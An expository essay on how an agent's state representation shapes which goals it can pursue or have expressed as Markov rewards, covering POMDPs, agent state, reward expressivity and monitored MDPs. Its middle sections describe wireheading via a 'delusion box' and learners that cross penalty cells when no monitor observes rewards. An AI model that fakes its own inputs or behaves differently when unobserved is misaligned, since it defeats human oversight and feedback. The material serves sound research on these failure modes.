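# How the choice of an agent's state shapes what it can come to want

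## States, observations, histories and memory

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and chooses actions in response, such as a thermostat, a chess program, a robot or a person. Its state is the information it can use when it chooses. This may be only the latest sensor reading, or it may include a record of everything that has happened to the agent so far. Designers often keep the state small because a small state takes little memory and is quick to learn with.

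The choice of state affects what the agent can aim at. If two situations leave the agent in the same state, it follows the same rule in both, and it will have difficulty with any goal that requires treating them differently. The state also affects whether a designer can express the goal in a form the agent can use, whether the agent can tell how well it is doing, and what it can become through training. Most exact results on these questions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards.

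### Markov decision processes

The basic model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as (S, A, T, R) and add a discount factor:

- S is a set of states of the world.
- A is a set of actions.
- T is the transition rule: T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
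- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is the immediate reward, a single number, that the agent can expect for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount γ keeps this infinite sum finite and gives early rewards more weight. Kaelbling and colleagues mention that the expected discounted sum also equals the expected undiscounted total if the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. The value of γ determines how far ahead the agent's goals effectively reach. For an agent that acts once an hour, a reward a day away counts for about 8 per cent of the same reward now if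 γ = 0.9, and about 79 per cent if γ = 0.99.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. A search that starts on low charge has a fixed probability of running the battery flat, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

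A state is "Markov" if the state and the current action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so that knowing the earlier past would not change them. The chapter treats this as a restriction on the state, not on the process. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For the can-collecting robot, "low" is Markov only if the risk of a flat battery is the same however the charge got low. If the risk also depended on the number of searches since the last recharge, "low" would leave out relevant information, and adding that number to the state would fix the problem. A photograph of a chessboard is also incomplete, because the right to castle depends on whether the king has already moved, which the photograph does not show.

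An agent that sees a Markov state doesn't need memory, at least for earning reward. Kaelbling and colleagues cite Howard's result that every finite MDP with discounted rewards and an infinite horizon has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

### When part of the world is hidden

Most agents do not see a Markov state. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds to an MDP a set Ω of observations and an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has brought the world to state s′. The world still changes state according to T, and rewards still depend on those states, but the agent receives only the observations. An MDP is the special case in which each observation reveals the state exactly.

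Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that finds its way around a large office building. Its motors sometimes overshoot, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. They call acting on the latest observation alone "hardly a promising approach", since the robot then does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing at random among several actions helps somewhat, because the robot then sometimes does the right thing in each of those places. To do really well, it has to remember what it has seen and done.

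An agent's history is the sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, … of its observations and actions up to the present. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes policies by how much of this history they use. In a POMDP, a memoryless policy maps the current observation to an action or to probabilities over actions, while a finite-memory policy can also use earlier observations and actions.

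### Environment state, observation and agent state

The word "state" is confusing because writers use it for the condition of the world, for what the agent sees of it, and for what the agent keeps in memory. The difference matters in a POMDP but hardly at all in an MDP. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates the environment state, which is generally private from the agent, from the agent state, which the agent constructs from its history and uses to pick its next action. The agent gets information about the environment state only through its observations, which it uses to form the agent state.

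*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) describes a case in which all of these differ. An agent runs a service station with room for one customer. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. The agent can serve in a slow mode, which costs nothing and has an even chance of finishing at each step, or in a fast mode, which costs $0.50 and always finishes in one step. At each step, the agent observes whether a customer arrived and whether one left. Its agent state is a single bit that records whether a customer is there now.

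The environment state has to contain much more than the agent's one bit. Slow service hurts the station's reputation in this simulated world, so the rate at which customers arrive depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. The agent's one bit cannot record any of this, but the agent can still behave well. The most profitable policy is to use the fast mode at every step, which earns an average of $0.50 a step and requires no knowledge of the station's reputation. A state can therefore leave out something important about the world and still be adequate for a particular goal.

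### How the agent state changes

A practical agent has limited memory and limited time to compute, and Dong and colleagues conclude that it cannot keep and reprocess an ever-growing history. It keeps an agent state and revises it at every step. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, use a rule of the same form, which in simple notation is

z′ = f(z, a, o)

Here z is the old agent state, a the action the agent has just taken, o the observation that followed, and z′ the new agent state. The policy then chooses the next action from z′ alone. The agent loses any information that f discards, unless a later observation provides it again.

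Suppose a robot is told to water a plant once a day. It stands beside the pot under a lamp that is always on. Once an hour it takes a picture, then either waters the plant or waits. Wet and dry soil look the same to its camera, and no clock is in view, so every picture is identical.

If f appends each new action and observation to z, the agent state is the full history and keeps all the information. But z grows without limit and never takes the same value twice, so the robot cannot directly reuse what it learned in one state in another. Even if every picture is identical, a choice between two actions every hour allows about 16.8 million histories in a day.

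If f adds the newest observation and drops the oldest, the agent state is an observation window, which holds the last k observations. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes this kind of state, whose size stays bounded however long the agent runs. With k = 1, the agent has only its current observation, and its policy is memoryless. For the plant robot, a window of a thousand pictures is no more useful than a window of one, because all the pictures are the same. The windows that Sinha and Mahajan discuss also hold past actions, which are useful to this robot. If it keeps its last 23 actions, it can follow the rule "water if none of these was a watering" and water exactly once every 24 hours.

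The robot could store less than the list of its actions. Let z be the number of hours it has waited since it last watered. The rule f sets z to 0 after a watering and adds 1 after a wait, and the policy is to water when z reaches 23. This counter has 24 possible values, and with it the robot can choose the same actions as it would with the list.

A compressed state like this loses nothing that matters if it meets two conditions given by Sinha and Mahajan. The agent state must predict both the next reward and the next agent state as well as the whole history would. Some policy over the agent state then does as well as the best policy over full histories. A belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible environment state, always meets both conditions, but a finite window might not.

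Authors differ on what the term "agent state" includes. Dong and colleagues include the agent's summary of its current situation, what it has learned about its environment, and even its internal clock. Sinha and Mahajan use the term for roughly the summary alone. In their narrower sense, lasting knowledge belongs with the policy, so an agent may know a lot while carrying almost nothing forward in its state from one step to the next.

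### Reward and wanting

Reinforcement learning expresses an agent's goal as a reward. The reward hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, holds that this is always possible. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace it to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, who wrote that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ..." as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the hypothesis was originally meant to organise thinking about goals and should not be called a dogma. Others have since treated it as a claim to prove or refute. Bowling and colleagues work out what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold, while Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argue that whole classes of tasks cannot be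 expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest state and action.

Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective when the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective when the reward reflects the observations of a designer, who may observe more than the agent does. For example, the plant's owner can push a finger into the soil and the robot cannot, so the owner could give a reward for moist soil that the robot could not calculate.

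Rewards also differ from wants, because an agent might receive rewards for something without coming to pursue it, or pursue something that nobody rewards. An agent wants an outcome in the behavioural sense if it reliably steers towards that outcome, and in the representational sense if it has an inner state that stands for the outcome and guides its actions.

The same machine can count as wanting something in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose someone hangs a clock in view of the plant robot's camera, and the robot follows the memoryless rule "water when the clock reads eight in the morning". Someone who judges by behaviour could say that the robot wants the plant watered, since it waters the plant every day, though the case weakens if a neighbour waters the plant at seven and the robot waters it again at eight. But the robot only reacts to a clock face, and nothing inside it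 represents a watered plant. The robot with the counter comes closer to the representational sense, because the counter tracks the time since the last watering and guides what the robot does. However, the counter also resets to 0 when the tank is empty and no water comes out, so it is unclear whether it represents the plant's condition or only the robot's own movements.

Bowling and colleagues object to purely behavioural definitions of goals. If a goal is just an ordering of policies from better to worse, pursuing it means carrying out the policy that defines it, which leaves little for intelligence to do. They start instead from preferences over histories, which an agent or designer can hold before knowing how the environment works. Starting there does not commit them to the representational sense of "goal", because the preferences may exist only in the designer's head.

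### Four questions about one robot

Whether a goal can be stated as a reward depends on the state. Suppose the plant robot's reward may depend only on its latest picture and action. With no clock on the wall, all the pictures are alike, so the designer can set only two rewards, one for watering and one for waiting. The best policy is to water every hour if the reward for watering is larger, and never to water if the reward for waiting is larger. If the two are equal, all policies are equally good. With the counter as the state, the designer can reward a watering at 23 and penalise one at any lower value.

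The robot can't tell from the current picture whether it is meeting the goal. A log of its actions records whether it made the watering motions today, but not whether any water reached the soil.

Without memory, no policy can reliably water the plant exactly once a day. The best the robot can do is water at random, with a probability of 1/24 each hour. This averages one watering a day, but the plant gets exactly one on only 38 per cent of days and none on 36 per cent. With the counter, it gets exactly one every day.

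Training can instil the goal only by changing what the robot does in each of its agent states. If the picture is its whole state, there is only one probability to adjust. With the counter, there are 24 separate choices to adjust, and one combination of them gives the right policy, but the robot may still not find it. If the only reward is for watering after 23 hours of waiting, a robot that starts by tossing a coin every hour will hardly ever receive it, because 23 waits in a row come up about once in eight million attempts.

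The service station example shows the same gap between what a state permits and what an agent learns. Dong and colleagues compared three learning agents that used the same one-bit summary of the situation. Two used simple methods: one estimated the arrival rate from past data, and the other tried small changes for a while. Neither left the slow mode. The third used a form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Its estimates were optimistic about actions it had seldom tried. Over two hundred simulated runs, its average earnings rose well above those from constant slow service.

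## What a goal can be about: the world, observations, actions or inner states

A utility function assigns a number to each item in a set, called its domain. An agent that maximises utility can prefer one thing to another only if both belong to the domain and receive different numbers. The choice of domain therefore determines what kind of thing the agent can care about. Suppose the owner of the plant robot puts a moisture probe in the pot, with its dial in view of the camera. The owner could then assign utilities to levels of soil wetness, readings on the dial, values of the robot's counter or the watering motions the robot makes. These are four different goals, though on an ordinary day they might all produce the same behaviour.

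### Four kinds of goal

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies goals in this way. The essay starts from a POMDP, removes the reward and the discount factor, and adds a set of internal states, which correspond roughly to the agent state. A utility function can then range over any of four things:

- Environment states. A paperclip maximizer sees the world through a computer screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Its utility is the number of paperclips in the universe, most of which never appear on the screen.
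- Observations. A virtual-reality bot wants to build itself a perfect virtual environment. An agent that plays a video game for the sight of a high score also belongs here.
- Internal states. A "happiness bot" cares only about being happy.
- Actions. A "twitch-bot" just wants to twitch.

The twitch-bot has no sensors, so it always receives the same empty observation. It has one internal state and two actions, twitching and not twitching. Its best policy is to twitch at every step, which it can do without memory because the action that meets its goal is always the same. If it wanted to twitch on every second step, one internal state would not be enough.

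Some agents mix these types. The essay's example is a person who wants the best consequences for the world but refuses to perform certain acts, and so cares about both environment states and actions. It can also be hard to tell which type of goal an agent has. If every environment state produces a different observation, any utility function over environment states can be rewritten exactly as one over observations. Many toy agents have environments like this, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they care about the world or about what they see of it.

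The essay assumes that the agent contains an explicit utility function and acts to maximise it. The essay's four types therefore classify what an agent wants in the representational sense. Two agents of different types may still want the same thing in the behavioural sense.

### The delusion box

A robot whose goal is for the dial to read "wet" can water the plant or put the probe in a glass of water. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study an extreme version of this choice, where the agent directly controls its own inputs. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function d that rewrites what it sees. When the environment sends an observation o, the agent receives d(o). They call the device that applies d a delusion box.

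A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that is part of its observation. A goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show that it has reached some goal, and a prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. A knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories that it had thought improbable.

Hibbard (2012) restates their argument about the reinforcement-learning agent in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can earn without the box. If the agent uses the box, it can expect at least p, because a working box always shows a reward of 1. If it does not, it can expect at most p·r + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that earns 0.8 on average without the box will choose the box once it is more than 83 per cent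 sure it exists, and it can explore until it is that sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents will also use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent won't use it consistently, presumably because an observation it wrote itself doesn't surprise it. Hibbard points out that these arguments are not complete proofs.

The paperclip maximizer gains nothing from the box, because a picture of a billion paperclips doesn't create any. But the agent still has to use what appears on a screen to calculate how many paperclips exist.

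### A utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps.

1. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history h. Each candidate model is a program q that gives probabilities for observations. The agent picks the program with the largest value of P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|), where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions, and |q| is the length of the program. This favours programs that are short and fit the history well.
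2. The chosen model, q₀, has variables of its own, some of which stand for things that the agent never observes directly. For each possible sequence z of their values, the agent works out how probable z is given its history. The utility of the history is the average u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z), taken over all z.

The designer has to write u before the agent has learned anything, and so cannot know what variables the agent's model will contain. Hibbard therefore writes the goal as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to part of its model. The agent at first acts only to learn, then switches to pursuing the described goal.

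His first example has an environment with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v but never r, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches r. The variables usually run through a cycle of seven configurations, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that s takes the wrong value. Two true-or-false variables have only four configurations, so the agent can infer that there is a third. The agent also has a delusion box, which it can use to set both of its observations to any values it chooses. It doesn't use the box, because it would then stop seeing s and v, its estimate of r would get worse with every random error, and its score would fall.

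In his second example, the goal is about something the agent can see. The agent must guess the next value of a variable s, which stays the same for four steps and then takes a new random value. With the box closed, the agent is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875. With the box open, it can no longer follow s, and its score drops to 0.5.

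If the goal changes slightly, so that the agent scores 1 for correctly guessing its next observation, it can open the box, show itself whatever it has just guessed, and score 1 every time. This agent opens the box, while the agent with the original goal keeps it closed, even though both have the same sensors and actions.

Hibbard offers these examples instead of a general proof. Both are guessing tasks, in which an agent directly loses points if it can no longer observe the world. He adds that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe, so it would have no reason to avoid the box or to use it. The description of the goal may also match nothing in the model, or several things, and the model may be wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a later note, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer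 and shooting himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

Hibbard proves that an agent won't get around the remedy by rewriting its own utility function to reward using the box. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement according to its current utility function, and that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program.

### Goals that the agent cannot perceive

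A goal is perceptible if the agent can work out from its own history whether it is being met. Hibbard's variable r is hidden, but it leaves traces in s and v. Other goals are about things that leave the agent no such traces. Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result.

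Kosoy's first formal example is an extreme case of this problem. An agent has two actions, left and right, and receives the same observation whichever it takes. Under one hypothesis, left leads to a state with reward 1 and right to a state with reward 0. Under the other, the rewards are swapped. The best policy is always to go left under the first hypothesis and always to go right under the second, but no experiment can give the agent any evidence about which is true.

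If the agent thinks both hypotheses are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of ½ per step. An agent that knew the truth would get 1 per step. The difference, called regret, stays at ½ per step forever. To avoid this, a designer might replace the hidden reward with its expected value given what the agent has seen. That value is ½ whatever the agent does, so regret measured this way is zero, but the agent still doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

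Alice is better off than this agent, because somebody could go to Africa and check whether the person is alive. Kosoy compares the agent to someone who values the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster, even though the world would look exactly the same whatever the monster's condition.

Her solution is to define states by what the agent could observe. An instrumental state specifies, for every action, the probability of each observation and the instrumental state that would follow. If two states in a model lead to the same predictions for everything the agent might do, they are one instrumental state and must have the same reward. In the example, the states with rewards 1 and 0 are the same instrumental state, so the problem cannot arise.

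An instrumental reward function assigns a reward to each instrumental state. It must be continuous and affine, where affine means that an even chance of two states is worth the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such function, the agent can carry out an experiment that is sure to end, and the results can be scored so that the average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

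The agent can therefore always estimate its reward by experiment, but the experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent called Clippy that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. Clippy can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. To keep any paperclips, Clippy must leave the shutter closed most of the time and work to make paperclips it does not see.

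Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the instrumental state and the agent's history. The agent can estimate these rewards by experiment as long as it remembers the history, but if it forgets, it may never be able to estimate them again.

Restricting goals to what an experiment could reveal excludes some goals that seem reasonable. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that could save someone by blocking a bullet, but would be destroyed in the process. If a destroyed robot receives one fixed observation for ever, everything that might happen after its destruction counts as a single instrumental state with a single reward. The robot then can't prefer dying to save the person over dying for nothing, yet many people do care about what happens after they die. Allowing rewards that no experiment can reveal would solve this, but would remove the guarantee that the agent can learn.

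### Rewards that exist but are not always seen

An agent may see its rewards only some of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is still bad.

A monitored MDP consists of an ordinary MDP and a monitor with its own states and actions. The environment generates a reward at every step, and the monitor determines whether the agent receives that reward or the symbol ⊥ ("not observed"). Every reward counts towards the agent's goal, even if the agent doesn't see it. A monitored MDP differs in this way from a POMDP, which hides the environment state rather than the reward.

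The agent has to do something when the reward is missing. Parisi and colleagues tried five versions of Q-learning on a grid of nine cells. Reaching the goal cell earned 1, and each step under monitoring cost 0.2. A second version of the grid added cells with a penalty of −10, and a third also made the agent press a button to switch monitoring on or off. The researchers ran each method 100 times, and within 10,000 steps it always settled on the same policy:

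- When a missing reward counted as 0, the agent walked over the penalty cells unmonitored and sought monitoring only where the reward was positive.
- When the agent skipped the update after a missing reward, it asked for monitoring at every step. In the grid with the button, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off.
- When the agent estimated environment rewards and monitoring costs separately and chose the action with the best total, it solved the two grids without a button. In the third it got stuck against a wall.
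- When it used the same two estimates but put environment rewards first, it again solved the two easier grids, but in the third it failed to switch monitoring off.
- When it kept a table of the average reward it had seen for each action in each cell, and used the table to fill in missing rewards, it found the best policy in all three grids.

The table works for much the same reason as Hibbard's remedy. It records what an action is worth in the environment, whatever the monitor is doing, so a penalty the agent has seen under monitoring still counts when there is no monitoring. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy if the agent can keep returning to every state, if every reward is visible in some circumstances, and if the monitor never reports a false reward. Not seeing every reward did slow learning, and when the rewards were noisy, a learner that always saw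 them was up to twice as fast.

An agent that has to act to see its rewards also needs a good way to explore. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent cannot see what a coin is worth unless it presses a button, which carries a penalty. A common way to explore is to assume that anything untried is excellent until experience shows otherwise. In this corridor, an agent that explores this way goes to the near coin, does not see its reward, and so never lowers its high estimate of the coin's value. It keeps going back to the near coin and never finds out that the far one is worth more.

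Their method separates exploration from earning reward. From time to time, the agent heads for whatever it has tried least, using estimates of how to get there that do not depend on rewards. The researchers compared this method with five others over 100 runs in each setting, and only theirs found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every environment and with every monitor.

Some rewards may never be visible. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see, which is either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. Their algorithm looks for hidden rewards for a while, then treats any reward it still hasn't seen as the worst possible, so in this example the agent takes the gold. The algorithm did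 better than the method from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five.

One of the detailed tests used a grid in which some cells had rewards that the agent could never see. The algorithm learned to avoid those cells, even when monitoring revealed the other rewards only 5 per cent of the time. The assumption happened to be correct in this grid, because the unseen rewards were −10, the worst possible. The agent would have avoided the same cells if they had held high rewards.

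Assuming the worst doesn't help if the agent never sees a reward, because every action looks equally bad. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if any policy could be optimal for some reward function that the agent cannot rule out. Kosoy's left-and-right example is hopeless in this sense.

### Histories that a hypothesis leaves unfinished

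A utility function can also range over whole histories, which is where Bowling and colleagues start their account of goals. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) apply this idea to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI normally maximises reward, but their version can maximise any continuous utility function over histories. "Continuous" here means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history almost determines its utility.

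They show that without some such condition, an agent may have no best policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses it. Whenever it plans to press the button, it would earn more by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever it earns nothing.

Another difficulty is that some hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. For example, a hypothesis might give the history so far a probability of 0.6, and its two possible continuations 0.3 and 0.2. The remaining 0.1 belongs to neither continuation. AIXI can't simply discard hypotheses like this, because no algorithm can identify them all.

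Researchers have often read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies at that point. On this reading, the utility function must assign a value to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter propose that the missing probability could equally represent ignorance about what happens next. They value a policy by its worst case over all the ways of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations, which they calculate with a formula called the Choquet integral. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, both readings give the same value, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, just as death does.

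The two readings can also lead to opposite choices. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 leaves half of the probability unassigned. Rewards at successive steps are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 has a value of ⅔. If it means ignorance, always choosing action 2 has a value of 4/3, because this environment has no reward of 0 and even the worst continuation gives 1 per step.

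A goal over histories is incomplete until someone specifies how to value the histories that a hypothesis leaves unfinished. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for treating the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, but they admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

### Can an agent care about anything except its inputs?

An agent can compute only with what it has received and stored, so all these goals may seem to be about its inputs. Hibbard's utility u(h) is a function of the agent's history, and the paperclip maximizer works with images on a screen, not with paperclips themselves. Hibbard accepts that it is impossible to compute utility from the actual state of the environment. He writes that the utility function in his first example refers to a variable in the agent's model, not the one in the world.

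But a computation's inputs can differ from what it is about. A ship's navigator calculates the ship's position from compass and speed readings. If someone has tampered with the compass, the navigator gets the position wrong, even though the calculation correctly reflects the readings. Hibbard gives the example of his own dogs, which are out of sight. Because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from his mental model of them, since he has no current observation of them.

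The distinction also affects behaviour. Of the two guessing agents described earlier, the one whose goal is about s keeps the delusion box closed, and the one whose goal is about its next observation opens it. Both are still maximising some function of their histories, but some utility function over histories fits any behaviour. If "caring only about inputs" covers both the agent that deceives itself and the agent that refuses to, we can't use it to predict what either will do.

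This reply does not explain what makes a variable in a model stand for one thing in the world rather than another. In Hibbard's first example, a reader can check that the agent's version of r corresponds to the real r, but the agent has only its own version. Suppose one plant robot tends a real plant and another tends a perfect imitation, and both have had the same history, so they have the same model and compute the same utility. If only one of them has a goal about a plant, the difference must lie outside the robots, perhaps in what caused their observations or in what their designer meant.

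The connection can also break as the agent learns. Hibbard expects agents to keep improving their models, and notes that the part of the model that matches the goal's description may change. Kosoy mentions work by De Blanc on "ontological crises", in which an agent has to translate its reward function from one way of describing the world into another. Her instrumental rewards avoid that problem because they depend only on what the agent could observe, not on how a model describes it. For the same reason, they exclude goals like the bodyguard's, which concern differences the agent could never observe.

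## Goals about the past that no reward on the current state can express

Suppose the plant robot now acts twice a day, and the clock it sees shows only "morning" or "evening". Its owner wants it to water the plant once a day, at either time. The robot should water in the evening only if it didn't water that morning, but the clock doesn't show whether it did. No reward that depends only on the clock reading and the robot's latest action can express this goal.

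A Markov reward can depend on the past only through what the current state records, so it cannot express many goals about what an agent has already done. Other goals are hard to express as a single numerical reward for different reasons, and complete memory would not always help.

### Alice and Bob

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for Bob, an agent that learns by maximising reward. Alice has to convey the task through a Markov reward. The environment has finitely many states, and Alice cannot change its states, its transition rule or its discount factor. Bob's policies are deterministic, with one action for each state. Alice's task can take three forms:

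- A set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower value. A weaker standard lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one.
- An ordering of policies. Alice might call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and leave the rest unranked. The reward has to give them values in the same order.
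- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might most want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, and otherwise to reach a halfway point within twenty.

If Alice had only one deterministic policy in mind, she could always express it. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) do this with a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does anything else. But learning agents often fail to find the best policy in a complex environment, so Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. The instruction "reach the goal as fast as possible" doesn't specify whether walking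 into the fire is worse than never leaving the start.

Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three forms, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences between policies to its meaning, so the theorem is about what the language can express. They state the theorem informally as the claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, Alice can express any such set by rewarding the acceptable actions.

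### A different action in each state

The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, in which Alice accepts only the two policies that take a different action in each state. The plant owner's goal has this form. The states are morning and evening, the actions are watering (1) and waiting (2), and the acceptable policies are watering only in the morning, every morning, or only in the evening, every evening.

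The robot's actions don't affect the clock, so the morning and evening rewards add up separately. Let Vᵢⱼ be the value of taking action i every morning and action j every evening. Then

Vᵢⱼ = f(i) + g(j)

where f(i) is the discounted total of all the morning rewards and g(j) that of all the evening rewards. It follows that

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = f(1) + g(2) + f(2) + g(1) = V₁₁ + V₂₂

Suppose the owner chooses rewards that give both acceptable policies the highest possible value, V. Then V₁₂ + V₂₁ is 2V, and so is V₁₁ + V₂₂. Neither V₁₁ nor V₂₂ can be more than V, so both must equal V. A robot that waters twice a day and a robot that never waters therefore do just as well as the two robots the owner wants. The owner can't meet the weaker standard either, which only requires both acceptable policies to beat both unacceptable ones, because V₁₂ + V₂₁ would then have to be larger than V₁₁ + V₂₂, and the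 two sums are equal.

The owner can still get her plant watered by rewarding morning watering and penalising evening watering. That reward expresses a narrower goal, because it no longer lets the robot choose when to water. Changing the discount factor would not solve the problem, and Abel and colleagues state that changing the transition rule would not either.

The two standards give different results for a slightly different goal, "water at most once a day". If the reward is −1 for each watering, the robot gets 0 a day by never watering, −1 by watering once and −2 by watering twice. All three acceptable policies beat the unacceptable one, so this reward meets the weaker standard. No reward meets the stricter standard, which requires the three acceptable policies to have equal values, because the equation above would then give watering twice a day the same value too.

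Abel and colleagues give another two-state example of a goal that no reward can express, though for a less interesting reason. Taking action 2 in the start state keeps the agent there forever. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the start state and action 1 in the other state. Under that policy the agent never reaches the other state, so a policy that takes action 2 in both states behaves identically and earns the same reward.

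### Always the same direction

In another of their examples, a robot moves on a grid, and its state is its position (x, y). Alice accepts four policies: always north, always south, always east and always west. A robot in the middle of the grid should continue east if it came from the west, and north if it came from the south, but its position is the same in both cases.

To see why this task is inexpressible, suppose that some Markov reward did express it. There is always a policy that is optimal from every cell, and here it would have to be one of the four, say "always east". Now consider "always north":

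- If "always north" is also optimal from every cell, north and east are equally good everywhere. The robot can then switch between them without losing anything, so some unacceptable policies are optimal too.
- If "always north" is not optimal from every cell, there is a cell where a different action would be better. By a standard result, changing the action in that one cell doesn't lower the policy's value from any cell. The changed policy is therefore at least as good as "always north", but Alice does not accept it.

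Abel and colleagues use the same reasoning to derive a general condition. A reward can express a set of acceptable policies only if it is possible to get from any policy in the set to any other by changing one state's action at a time, without leaving the set. Alice's four policies differ from one another in every cell, so they fail this condition.

The grid example has a weakness, however, because Alice's set excludes some policies that move the robot exactly as an accepted policy does. From a fixed start, a robot that always goes east visits only one row, so a policy that goes east in that row and north everywhere else produces the same path. If Alice accepted every policy that takes the robot in a straight line from its starting cell, she could express the task with a reward of 1 for any move from the starting cell and any move that continues straight away from it, and 0 for everything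 else. A push against the outer wall would count as a move.

A shorter article with the same title, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), has an example without this weakness. A robot starts in the corner of a grid and has to go all the way around an obstacle in the middle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through every cell of the loop, and in each cell the right move depends on which way the robot has been going. Any reward that makes both directions optimal also makes turning back optimal.

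### Testing whether a reward exists

Alice can find out whether her task is expressible before she tries to train Bob. The method of Abel and colleagues relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards:

V = Σ ρ(s, a) · R(s, a)

Here ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Alice can calculate ρ for each policy without knowing the rewards. Each requirement that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards R(s, a). Alice can use a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the rewards that satisfy these inequalities by the widest margin. If the widest possible margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

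An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, and one with ten states has 59,049, so comparing every acceptable policy with every unacceptable one would soon become impractical. Abel and colleagues show that it is enough to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action. The test's running time therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and of Alice's description of the task.

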